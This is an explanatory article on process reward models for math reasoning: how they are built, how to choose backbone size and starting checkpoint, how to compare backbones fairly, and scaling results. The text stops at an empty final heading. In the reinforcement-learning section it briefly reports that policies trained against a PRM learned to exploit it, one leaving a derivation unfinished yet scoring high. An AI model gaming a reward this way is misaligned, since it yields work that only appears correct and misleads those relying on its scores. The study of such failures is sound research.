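# Choosing the size and starting checkpoint of a process reward model

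## What a process reward model is and what its backbone does

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that scores each step of a written solution, usually by giving the probability that the step is correct. The idea developed around mathematics problems, where solutions divide naturally into lines and one wrong line can spoil the answer. A PRM is built from an ordinary language model, which is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. The network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training. To make a PRM, a developer fine-tunes the network, which means training it a little further, on solutions whose steps are labelled.

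Another model, the generator, writes the solutions. Sometimes the generator is being trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its weights to make higher-reward outputs more likely. It is then called the policy, and the PRM can supply the reward. A PRM is also useful without such training. In best-of-N, the generator writes N solutions to a problem and the system keeps the one the PRM scores highest. "Verifier" is the general word for any model that checks solutions this way.

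The main alternative to a process reward model is an outcome reward model (ORM), which gives one score to the whole solution and is trained on labels that record only whether the final answer was right. Those labels cost almost nothing because a program can compare the answer with a reference, while step labels usually need people. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school problems and had annotators mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

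Step labels cost more to collect than outcome labels, but they show where the error is. Lightman and colleagues argue that an ORM has a harder learning problem because it has to work out which line is wrong from a single label for the whole solution. On hard problems most sampled solutions contain an error, so one more "wrong" label adds little information. Outcome labels also mark a solution correct when it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

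PRMs come in two forms, both listed in *VeriGate* (2026). Discriminative PRMs output a score directly, and generative PRMs write a critique before reaching a verdict. "PRM" on its own usually means the discriminative kind.

### From language model to step scorer

The developer cuts each solution into steps, often at line breaks, and puts a marker token after each one. The network processes the problem and the solution in a single pass. At every token it computes a hidden state, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that summarizes the text up to that point. A small output layer, the scoring head, turns the hidden state at each marker into a score. The rest of the network is a language model called the backbone.

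Language models of this type compute each position using only earlier text, so the score after step 4 depends on the problem and steps 1 to 4 but not on step 5. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) connects this property to the use of PRMs during search, when the later steps do not exist yet.

One of the two ways to build the head is to replace the layer that predicts the next token. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) did this in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, putting two linear layers in its place. In the 7-billion-parameter model that Qwen published, the step score is the probability that the marker belongs to the positive class.

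The other way keeps the original output layer and gives some of its tokens a new meaning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, picked two special tokens to stand for "has potential" and "no potential" and trained the model to predict one or the other after each step. This runs in standard training software without changes to the network. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) had already read outcome scores from a single reserved token. Lightman and colleagues used three labels (positive, negative and neutral), but Wang and colleagues found little difference between using two labels and three.

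Training then minimizes the binary cross-entropy loss. In the form that Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, give for a solution of H steps, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\Big[c_i\log p_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the label marks step i as correct and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the model's score for that step. Only one of the two terms survives for each step. A correct step with a score of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and the same step with a score of 0.1 costs about 2.3, so confident mistakes dominate the total.

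The formula varies slightly between papers. *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) sums over steps where Li and Li average, and Wang and colleagues omit the minus sign, so the trainer has to maximize their version. The code in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) produces class scores at every token but computes the loss only at step boundaries.

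For an ORM the sum has one term, and the label is whether the final answer is correct. The two models can otherwise be identical. In *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark of tasks that require calls to external tools, both start from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and use the same kind of linear head. The ORM has one scoring token at the end of the solution, while the PRM has one after each step, or as many as four within a step. A PRM is defined by having labels that describe the steps, because an ORM can also make a prediction after every step. The ORM of Uesato and colleagues does this, but its target each time is whether the finished solution reached the reference answer.

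### What a step label records

Step labels are defined in different ways, and the meaning of the model's score depends on the definition. Uesato and colleagues label a step by whether the steps so far are correct, so every step from the first major mistake onward counts as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues train only on the steps up to and including the first incorrect one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) justifies concentrating on the first error by noting that the correctness of later steps is ambiguous, since a step can follow logically from a false one.

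Wang and colleagues label steps without human labelers, defining a good step as one from which the right answer is still reachable. They have a model finish the solution eight times from each step and mark the step positive if any of the eight reaches the known answer. Zhang and colleagues object that this turns a PRM into a value model, which predicts future success, whereas a PRM should evaluate the current step. The model can reach the right answer from a wrong step by luck, or miss it from a correct step because the continuation is poor. Their objection is fair as a matter of definition, though many published PRMs have been trained on such labels.

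### What the backbone contributes and what the head contributes

Nearly all the weights belong to the backbone. The head in *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models on multiple-choice tasks, is a single vector w, and the score is its product with the hidden state h:

$$z = w^{\top}h$$

Qwen3-0.6B has roughly 0.6 billion parameters and a hidden state with 1,024 entries, so the head adds 1,024 parameters, fewer than two for every million in the backbone.

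The head computes one score per step as a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in the hidden state, so it cannot do algebra. The hidden state must already contain whatever separates a sound step from an unsound one. The backbone therefore does the mathematical work of extracting the conditions from the problem, tracking each quantity from line to line, and representing when a line does not follow from the one before.

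Fitting only a head to an untuned backbone probably works less well than fine-tuning the backbone too. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a control experiment in which the researchers fitted new heads, with the same labels, to the hidden states of an untuned 27-billion-parameter model and to those of their fine-tuned judge. The heads on the untuned model did much worse on three benchmarks. Those benchmarks compare whole responses, so the result applies to step scoring only by analogy, but it suggests that fine-tuning changes what the backbone represents as well as how the head uses it. Lightman and colleagues needed low learning rates, meaning small weight updates, to keep training stable, because classification is very different from next-token prediction.

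### Kinds of starting checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at some stage of training. The one from which verifier training starts is the initialization. Three kinds are common:

- A base checkpoint has been through pretraining only, the long first phase of next-token prediction on general text.
- An instruction-tuned checkpoint is a base model after further training to answer requests, usually with worked solutions among the examples.
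- A math-specialized checkpoint has had extra pretraining or tuning on mathematics.

These kinds of checkpoint overlap. Lightman and colleagues trained the base version of GPT-4 for two passes over MathMix, a collection of about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, before training it on step labels. Their backbone was therefore specialized for math but not instruction-tuned. Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models, which are both math-specialized and instruction-tuned. A performance gap between two checkpoints can therefore have more than one cause unless they differ in only one respect.

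A PRM can also start from the weights of an existing verifier. Uesato and colleagues initialized theirs from their trained ORM because they had so few human-labelled solutions.

### From step scores to a solution score

Best-of-N needs one number per solution. The simplest rule takes the minimum of the step scores:

$$S = \min_{i}\, p_i$$

Wang and colleagues score a solution by its lowest step score, as do Li and Li, because a deduction fails if any step fails. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores instead, which gives the probability that every step is correct and slightly penalizes long solutions. The choice made little difference in their tests. Using the PRM to select from 1,860 solutions per problem solved 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

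Zhang and colleagues found that the right rule for combining step scores depends on the labels. If the labels record future success, the score at the last step already reflects the whole solution and works better than the minimum or the product of the step scores. If the labels are about the steps themselves, whether from people or from a model acting as judge, the minimum and the product work better.

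Li and Li show the step scores for a solution to the problem of finding all values of x that satisfy x = √(11 − 2x) + 4. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the solution, and a PRM trained with the cross-entropy loss scored it.

| Step | Result of the step | Status | PRM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x − 4 = √(11 − 2x) | correct | 0.916 |
| 2 | (x − 4)² = (√(11 − 2x))² | correct | 0.882 |
| 3 | x² − 8x + 16 = 11 − 2x | correct | 0.848 |
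| 4 | x² − 8x + 5 = 2x | first error | 0.628 |
| 5 | x² − 10x + 5 = 0 | after the error | 0.584 |
| 6 | (x − 5)(x − 1) = 0 | after the error | 0.489 |
| 7 | final answer: 5 and 1 | after the error | 0.399 |

Step 4 subtracts 11 from both sides, which should leave −2x on the right, but the minus sign is missing. To detect this error, the backbone has to retain the right-hand side of step 3 and compare it with the right-hand side of step 4.

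Step 5 illustrates the ambiguity after a first error, since it follows correctly from the faulty line above it. Step 6 introduces a new error, because (x − 5)(x − 1) expands to x² − 6x + 5, which is the expression that a correct step 4 would have led to. The final answer is still wrong, because x = 5 is the only solution and x = 1 does not satisfy the original equation (√9 + 4 is 7).

The solution's score is its lowest step score, 0.399, so in best-of-N it loses to any candidate whose weakest step scores higher. Multiplying the step scores would give about 0.05. Li and Li's ORM gave the whole solution 0.475.

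The PRM does less well at locating the error. Its score falls most sharply at the faulty step, from 0.848 to 0.628, but the PRM still rates that step as more likely right than wrong. A cut-off of 0.5 would put the first error at step 6, two steps late. That would be a miss on ProcessBench, a Qwen benchmark for finding the earliest wrong step.

If every step from the fourth onward is labeled "incorrect", the average loss on this solution is about 0.49, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from those four steps.

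We can't tell from one solution why the score declines slowly. The backbone may have represented the lost sign only weakly. The labels may also be a cause, because the PRM was trained on *Math-Shepherd* data, where a wrong step can get a positive label if a continuation returns to the right equation, much as step 6 does here. The loss function also plays a part. With Li and Li's loss, which ranks steps against each other, the score falls from 0.482 to 0.004 at step 4, though they chose this example to promote that loss.

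### The four decisions

Anyone who trains a PRM has to settle four things about the backbone.

1. **Size.** Zhang and colleagues released PRMs with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, and others have released much smaller ones. A larger backbone costs more memory and time on every solution it scores, and best-of-N incurs that cost N times per problem.
2. **Starting checkpoint.** The candidates are the base, instruction-tuned and math-specialized checkpoints described above, and their combinations.
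3. **Weight sharing.** The PRM can be a separate network with its own history, a separate network that starts as a copy of the generator, or an extra head on the generator itself.
4. **Strength relative to the generator.** In the example above, a PRM with a 7-billion-parameter backbone scored the work of a model ten times its size. Whether a verifier can usefully judge a stronger model than itself is a separate matter from how good it is on average.

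These decisions constrain each other. For example, a developer who puts a scoring head on the generator also fixes the reward model's size, starting checkpoint and strength relative to the generator.

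## How to compare two backbones fairly

Two PRMs can score differently for many reasons unrelated to their backbones. To measure the effect of the backbone, a developer changes only the backbone and the few training settings that have to change with it.

### Training the two models

Both models should train on the same labelled steps, because changing the labels alone can change the score substantially. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter backbone on four sets of labels, and the resulting PRMs scored from 28.9 to 56.5 on ProcessBench. Even two careful labelling methods can produce scores about a point apart. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports an F1 of 67.5 for a 14-billion-parameter PRM whose labels came from repeated votes on each step, and 66.4 for the same backbone when the labelling model saw the reference answer.

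The learning rate is the main setting that should differ, because one rate rarely suits every size. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), the 1.5-billion-parameter PRM trains at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the 7-billion one at 3 × 10⁻⁶, with the same batch size and number of passes through the data. If only one backbone gets a tuned rate, the comparison favours it. A fair procedure is to try the same few rates on each size and keep the best one for that size on development problems that are in neither the training set nor the test set. Similarly, *AceMath* (2024) trains reward models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters for one pass through the data each, which keeps the data equal but may leave some sizes further from their best than others.

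Each configuration also needs at least three random seeds. The seed determines factors such as the order of the training examples, so repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds shows how much the score varies when the configuration stays the same.

Finally, the developer removes test problems from the training data. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes its problems from the test sets of four public datasets, including MATH, a collection of competition problems. PRM800K, the human-labelled set from Lightman and colleagues, also uses MATH problems, so *ProcessBench* dropped every PRM800K sample that shared a problem with the benchmark when training its own baseline PRM. Leaked problems probably help a large backbone more than a small one, because the large one can memorize more. A developer can't remove problems that a checkpoint saw in pretraining, so newer checkpoints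 may keep some advantage.

### Step accuracy and ProcessBench

Step accuracy, the share of steps that the PRM labels correctly, is easy to misread because most steps are correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses a PRM800K test subset in which 129 of 1,152 steps contain errors, so a model that calls every step correct would reach 88.8%. Accuracy should therefore be reported separately for correct and incorrect steps.

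ProcessBench builds that separation into its score. It contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The solutions cover 400 grade-school problems from GSM8K and 1,000 problems each from MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Because the models break their solutions into lines differently, Zheng and colleagues had a language model re-split every solution into steps of similar size. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then marked the earliest wrong step or found no error. Three experts read each solution, with up to two more if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts gave the same verdict, which removed about 30% of them.

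Scoring a PRM on the benchmark takes four operations:

1. The PRM scores every step of a solution.
2. The first step that scores below a threshold becomes the predicted error. If no step does, the prediction is that the whole solution is correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.5.
3. On a solution with an error, the prediction counts only if it names the exact step.
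4. For each of the four subsets, F1 combines the accuracy on solutions with an error, $a_e$, and the accuracy on fully correct solutions, $a_c$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so it stays close to the lower one. One of Zhang and colleagues' PRMs passed 95.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors, for an F1 of 7.7. The overall score is the plain average of the four subset scores, so one GSM8K solution counts two and a half times as much as one from any other subset.

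A fixed threshold of 0.5 would penalize a PRM that ranks steps well but scores them high, as in the earlier worked example. For two PRMs that output scores on another scale, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on GSM8K and used it on all four subsets. A cleaner method is to choose each backbone's threshold by the same rule on development problems.

The benchmark's labels are also less certain for harder problems. The first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the correct GSM8K solutions but on only 47.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with errors. Zheng and colleagues warn that some Olympiad-level labels may still be wrong.

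### Best-of-N and its baselines

In a best-of-N test, both PRMs must choose from the same N solutions to each problem. The accuracy of the chosen answers means little without three reference points:

- The accuracy of a single sample is what the generator achieves with no selection.
- Majority vote, also called self-consistency, returns the most frequent final answer among the N and needs no verifier.
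- Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions has the correct answer. No way of choosing among the candidates can beat it.

Majority vote is the most important baseline because it needs only the samples. Zhang and colleagues drew eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks. Majority vote averaged 66.2% and pass@8 averaged 74.7%, and none of their early PRMs beat majority vote.

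A useful summary is the share of the reachable gain that the PRM delivers:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{PRM} - \text{vote}}{\text{pass@}N - \text{vote}}$$

In an invented example, a single sample solves 54% of problems, majority vote solves 60%, the PRM's choice solves 66%, and pass@N is 85%. The PRM gains 12 points over a single sample, but majority vote gains 6 of those points without a PRM. The PRM's share of the reachable gain is therefore 6 of the 25 points between majority vote and pass@N, or 24%. The share is negative when the PRM does worse than majority vote.

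The share becomes unstable when its denominator is small. On GSM8K, pass@8 was 98.1% and the vote 96.7%, so the denominator is 1.4 points, and a change of 0.4 points in the PRM's accuracy moves the share by 29 percentage points. On OlympiadBench, where the denominator is 15.2 points, the same change moves the share by less than 3 percentage points.

The developer also has to choose the rule that turns step scores into a solution score before looking at the test results, because the rule can change which PRM ranks higher. When Zhang and colleagues used the lowest step score, a PRM trained on human labels got 65.6% and one trained on 860,000 automatically labelled samples got 64.1%. When they used the last step's score, the first got 64.7% and the second got 66.7%.

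### Why best-of-N and ProcessBench can disagree

The four PRMs from Zhang and colleagues have the same backbone but different labels. The best-of-8 column below uses the product of the step scores. The last column gives the detection rate on ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 | Flaw found behind a right answer |
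|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations reach the answer (Math-Shepherd data) | 440k | 64.3 | 28.9 | 3.8 |
| Continuations reach the answer (Qwen data) | 860k | 65.9 | 40.1 | 22.2 |
| Language model as judge (Qwen data) | 860k | 65.3 | 46.5 | 26.2 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264k | 64.9 | 56.5 | 38.2 |

The two measures rank the PRMs in opposite orders, except for the Math-Shepherd model, which comes last on both. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to best-of-N checking only the final answer. They had people examine the generator's solutions with right answers and found a flawed step in 5.1% of those on GSM8K and 43.4% of those on Omni-MATH. A PRM that detects the flaw may choose a solution with a wrong answer instead and lose credit, while one that misses it gets credit for the right answer, so its best-of-N score overstates its ability to check reasoning.

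They also argue that tuning PRMs for best-of-N has pushed some of them towards scoring only the final answer. When step scores are combined by taking their product or minimum, the lowest one decides most selections. In four of the public PRMs they examined, that lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions. Labels don't seem to be the whole cause, because this happened in 44.5% of solutions with the PRM released with *Math-Shepherd*, but in only 9.8% with a Qwen backbone trained on the public Math-Shepherd data.

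The best-of-8 ranking of the human-labelled PRM and the 860,000-sample PRM trained on continuations is weak evidence. The two differ by only one point on best-of-8, and about two-thirds of that gap comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math. On ProcessBench, they differ by 16 points in the opposite direction.

This experiment varied the labels, not the backbone, so it doesn't show how often two backbones trained on the same labels would rank differently on best-of-N and on finding errors. A larger backbone could plausibly improve on best-of-N by solving the problem itself and recognizing the right answer, while improving little at finding errors. Developers should report both measures and give more weight to the one that matches the intended use.

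### The gain from reinforcement learning

If the PRM is meant to train a policy, the most direct test is to train a policy with each PRM and measure the policy's accuracy on held-out problems before and after training, against reference answers. Both runs use the same starting policy, training problems and number of updates. *DRT* (2026) uses this design and varies only the size of the Qwen3 model that supplies the reward. Its design applies to ordinary PRMs better than its results do, because its problems involve images and its reward models see reference steps.

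A policy's reward is no substitute for its accuracy. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes that reward values from different PRMs are not comparable. The policies trained in that paper also learned to exploit the reward. One began a correct derivation, left it unfinished and still got a high score.

In this test the two PRMs can't score the same solutions, since the policies diverge once their rewards differ. That adds randomness, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* repeats its reinforcement learning with three seeds. Best-of-N and ProcessBench results are much more common, probably because full training runs take so much compute.

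### How much of a difference is noise

Suppose a best-of-N test has 500 problems and the system solves about half of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems as a random draw from a larger population. The standard error of the measured accuracy p over n problems is then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points, and a 95% interval extends about 4.4 points each way. If the two backbones faced different sets of 500 problems, the standard error of the gap between them would be 3.2 points. Only a gap above about 6 points would stand out from chance.

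Giving both backbones the same problems removes much of this noise, because a hard problem tends to be hard for both. Score each problem +1 if only backbone A's choice is right, −1 if only backbone B's is, and 0 otherwise. Say the two disagree on 60 problems, with A right on 35 and B right on 25. The difference is 10/500, or 2 points, and its standard error is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{500}\sqrt{60 - \frac{10^2}{500}} \approx 0.015$$

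or about 1.5 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to +5, so the result is compatible with no difference at all. With the same rate of disagreement, a 2-point gap would need about 1,150 problems to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

Having both PRMs choose from the same candidate solutions should reduce the noise further. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across many pairs of language models that the variance of a paired difference is roughly p(1 − p), which at 50% accuracy corresponds to about 125 disagreements in 500 problems. Two PRMs that share candidates should disagree less often, because one can succeed where the other fails only on problems that have both right and wrong candidates.

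Some randomness remains because the generator could have written different candidates. Averaging the results over several sets of N solutions per problem reduces this randomness. In Miller's worked example, sampling four answers per question instead of one halved the variance.

A paired test compares two particular trained models, so a claim about backbones also needs the spread across training seeds. That spread isn't enough on its own because, as Sida Wang points out, rerunning on the same questions can't measure the noise from the choice of questions.

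ProcessBench needs a different calculation because F1 isn't a simple proportion. A developer can bootstrap it by redrawing the test solutions at random with replacement many times and recomputing F1 each time. One of the two accuracies that F1 combines can be based on few solutions. Omni-MATH has only 241 fully correct solutions, and at 80% accuracy the standard error on those is about 2.6 points. For step accuracy, the developer should group steps by solution, because steps from the same solution are not independent. On a reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, Miller found that ignoring such grouping made the standard error three times too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies standard methods like these to a table of per-question results.

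### Confounds in comparisons of released models

Released PRMs usually differ in more than their backbones, and any of the following can pass for an effect of size or starting checkpoint.

- Labels. In the table above, the source of the labels goes with a spread of almost 28 points of F1 on one backbone.
- Data volume. Zhang and colleagues credit more data for the rise from 28.9 to 40.1 between the 440,000-sample and 860,000-sample sets. But the larger set also used newer models to write and continue the solutions, so volume may not deserve all the credit.
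- Teacher model, meaning the model that supplies the labels. How it is run matters too. In *ScalePRM*, labels from repeated votes matched the researchers' own annotations on 89% of steps, against 76% for labels from a single check.
- Model generation. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 29.1 on ProcessBench when Zheng and colleagues prompted it to check solutions, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the same size but newer, scored 58.0. Staying within one model family avoids this, but it limits the choice of checkpoints. *AceMath* uses the general Qwen2.5-Instruct family instead of the math-specialized one because it comes in more sizes.
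- Step format. Qwen recommends double line breaks between steps for its PRM800K model. *OpenR* (2024) trains its PRM to predict "+" or "-" after a special step token. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) lets any run of tokens count as a step and aims for about 16 pieces per solution. A PRM may lose accuracy on a benchmark simply because the benchmark cuts steps differently from its training data.

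A single study can also confound size with starting checkpoint. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) compares an 8-billion-parameter reward model with smaller ones of 1 and 3 billion, and starts the smaller ones from instruction-tuned checkpoints instead of base ones to help them. That makes sense for building the best small PRM, but if the instruction tuning did help, the measured gap understates the effect of size.

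## Choosing a size: results from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Larger backbones generally make better process reward models, but the gain depends on the range of sizes, the test and the labels. The evidence comes from sweeps that train the same kind of verifier on several backbone sizes with the rest of the recipe fixed, and from released pairs of models that differ mainly in size.

### Seven sizes of Qwen2.5

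Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the widest sweep of step classifiers in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*. They started from seven Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, gave each one a scoring head, and trained it on steps labelled right or wrong. All seven PRMs scored output from the same generator.

Accuracy rose quickly through the smaller sizes and more slowly after that. Chen and colleagues conclude that beyond some size the extra accuracy is small relative to the extra compute. They plot the results as a curve without a table of values and don't name the size at which the gains slow down. They measure accuracy on MATH-500 and PRM800K but don't make clear whether the PRM800K figure counts correctly classified steps or solved problems. The sweep is therefore good evidence for the shape of the curve but poor evidence for the gain at any particular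 size.

"Diminishing returns" can also mean either a smaller gain per added parameter or a smaller gain per doubling of size. If every doubling added exactly 1.5 points, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (3.8 doublings) would add 5.7 points for 6.5 billion extra parameters. Going from 7 to 72 billion (3.4 doublings) would add 5.0 points for 65 billion extra parameters. The gain per parameter would fall about elevenfold while the gain per doubling stayed constant. Chen and colleagues' conclusion is about accuracy relative to compute, and it would hold whether or not the gain per doubling falls. A developer choosing between 7 and 14 billion parameters needs to know the gain per doubling, and calculating it requires published numbers.

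Chen and colleagues use size as a stand-in for pretraining compute, because larger models take more compute to pretrain. The gain from a larger backbone therefore includes the effect of any mathematics the model learned from that extra compute. A smaller model with better pretraining might match it.

### How long to train each size

Chen and colleagues also tracked accuracy over about 5,000 training steps (weight updates). Accuracy stayed flat at first, then jumped, then rose slowly. The plotted values range from roughly 82% to 86% on PRM800K and from 74% to 82% on MATH-500, so stopping too early could lower accuracy by several points. They call the jump "emergence" and suggest that a PRM needs a critical amount of training before it can use the information in the data.

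There are more ordinary explanations. Most steps in a typical dataset are correct, so a new PRM can reduce its loss early on by giving every step a high score, which doesn't help it choose between solutions. Accuracy can also stay flat while the PRM improves, because the scores of a right and a wrong solution may move towards each other for many updates, but the PRM's choice changes only when their order flips.

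Chen and colleagues don't state the size of the backbone behind these curves, so they don't show whether larger backbones jump earlier. If larger backbones do, a sweep that gives every size the same number of updates could compare one backbone after its jump with another still on the plateau. A developer can guard against this by plotting accuracy on development problems for each size and training until the curve levels off after the jump. Stopping as soon as accuracy stalls could end the run on the first plateau.

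### The Qwen pair at 7 and 72 billion parameters

The clearest published comparison of models that differ greatly in size comes from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Zhang and colleagues released in January 2025 with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Both models started from the same kind of checkpoint and trained on filtered labels. Zhang and colleagues located the first error in each solution in two ways, by sampling continuations as in *Math-Shepherd* and by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct check the steps, and kept only the solutions on which the two methods agreed.

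The table gives the ProcessBench results, with F1 and the two accuracies that it combines.

| Subset | Errors located, 7B | Errors located, 72B | Correct passed, 7B | Correct passed, 72B | F1, 7B | F1, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.0 | 78.7 | 96.4 | 97.9 | 82.4 | 87.3 |
| MATH | 68.0 | 74.2 | 90.4 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.7 | 67.9 | 85.5 | 82.0 | 67.5 | 74.3 |
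| Omni-MATH | 55.2 | 64.8 | 83.0 | 78.8 | 66.3 | 71.1 |
| Average | 62.7 | 71.4 | 88.8 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 78.3 |

The gain per doubling of size is

$$\frac{78.3 - 73.5}{\log_2(72/7)} = \frac{4.8}{3.36} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

The difference of 4.8 points is too large to be an accident of which solutions are in the benchmark, since a rough calculation from the subset sizes puts the standard error of each average at about 0.8 points. But Zhang and colleagues report only one model of each size, so this standard error doesn't include variation between training seeds. Two sizes are also too few to show whether the gain per doubling shrinks as models grow. The gain of 1.4 points per doubling is an average over the whole range, and the step from 7 to 14 billion parameters may well add more than the step from 36 to 72 billion.

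All of the gain comes from finding errors. The larger model locates 8.7 points more of them on average, but it also passes fewer correct solutions on the three harder subsets, so it seems to be stricter as well as better. Raising the cut-off score makes a PRM stricter. A higher cut-off for the 7-billion-parameter model might recover part of the difference, although it would also reject more correct solutions.

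The larger model is also better at spotting a flawed step in a solution that reaches the right answer. Across all 521 such solutions, it detects about 66%, compared with about 56% for the smaller model. Zhang and colleagues report a smaller gap, with average detection rates of 58.1% and 53.9%, because their average gives a quarter of its weight to GSM8K. That dataset has only seven such solutions, of which the larger model caught two and the smaller model three.

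The improvement is smaller in best-of-8. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the generator, the 7-billion PRM averaged 67.6% over seven benchmarks and the 72-billion PRM averaged 69.3%, a gain of about half a point per doubling. The smaller PRM achieved about 16% of the reachable gain over majority vote, and the larger one about 36%. Most of the difference comes from MMLU STEM, which has multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, and Minerva Math. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points on the first and 3.4 on the second, and changed by less than a point on each of the other five. One possible reason is that a larger backbone encodes more facts outside mathematics, which would help with science questions even if its checking of algebra had hardly improved.

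With 64 candidates per problem and a different mix of benchmarks, the gap grew to 3.1 points (59.2% versus 56.1%). This gap is less reliable than it looks, because almost half of the average gain across the six benchmarks comes from three competition problems. The larger PRM solved one more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and two more of the 40 in AMC 2023. On MATH-500, the two PRMs tied at 87.8%.

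Zhang and colleagues also tested a smaller pair of PRMs from another developer, Skywork. These have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and build on Qwen2.5-Math. They scored 36.4 and 42.1 on ProcessBench, a gain of about 2.6 points per doubling in size. About three-quarters of the gain came from the two easier subsets, GSM8K and MATH. Neither Skywork model beat majority vote in best-of-8 with the 7-billion-parameter generator.

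A larger backbone also needs more memory and computation. At two bytes per weight, the usual format for running these models, the weights of a 7-billion PRM take up about 14 gigabytes. Those of a 72-billion PRM take up about 144, more than a current 96-gigabyte data-center GPU can hold. The 72-billion PRM also needs about ten times as much arithmetic to score a solution. Gaining 4.8 points of F1 may justify this when the PRM filters a small number of important solutions, but may not when it scores millions.

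### Qwen3 backbones from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports a newer sweep of Qwen3 backbones with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. Most developers would train a PRM in this size range.

The method in that paper, called RSP, differs from an ordinary step classifier. After each step the model outputs two probabilities. One, α, is the chance that the step breaks a derivation that was valid so far, and the other, β, is the chance that it repairs a derivation that contained an error. If $p_t$ is the probability that the derivation is valid after step t, then

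$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

and $p_t$ is the step score. Because the last score depends on all the earlier ones, a label for the final answer can train the predictions for the intermediate steps too. The training data combine a fifth of PRM800K's human step labels with outcome labels, at a ratio of one to three.

RSP improved with size on all four tests: ProcessBench, best-of-N, beam search and reinforcement learning. A version trained on step labels alone was worse at every size. The paper shows the sweep as a plot, but gives full numbers for beam search with the 1.7- and 4-billion backbones. In every beam search run, Qwen3-1.7B extends each of four partial solutions in 4, 8 or 12 ways at each step, and the PRM keeps the best four results.

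The table shows each PRM's average accuracy over six settings, which combine two benchmarks (MATH-500 and Gaokao, named after China's university entrance exam) with three numbers of extensions.

| How the PRM was trained | 1.7B | 4B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 50.3 | 57.0 | 6.7 |
| Final-answer label as the target for every step | 62.8 | 68.8 | 6.0 |
| Step labels, plus the model's own confident guesses as labels | 59.7 | 59.7 | 0.0 |
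| Step labels, plus the final-answer label on the last step | 60.6 | 68.9 | 8.3 |
| Model of where the first error occurs, with both kinds of label | 59.6 | 62.3 | 2.7 |
| RSP, with both kinds of label | 63.8 | 71.9 | 8.1 |

Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters is only 1.2 doublings, so a gain of 6 to 8 points is large. That gain isn't comparable with the 1.4 points per doubling on ProcessBench, because beam search uses the PRM's scores at every step, which gives a better PRM many chances to change the outcome. The same increase in size added 8 points with some training methods but nothing when the labels were the model's own guesses. A developer who tested only that method would have concluded that size didn't matter.

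Filling in the missing sizes with ProcessBench scores from different papers makes little sense. The 4-billion RSP model scored 65.8 and the 14-billion *ScalePRM* model scored 67.5, but Qwen's 7-billion PRM scored 73.5 in its developers' own test. Even the same model's score can change between papers. When *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tested Qwen's 7-billion PRM, the model scored 70.5, with nearly all of the difference on the MATH subset (67.3 instead of 77.6). At 1.4 points per doubling, this 3-point discrepancy is about as large as the effect of a fourfold increase in size.

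### Outcome-level verifiers

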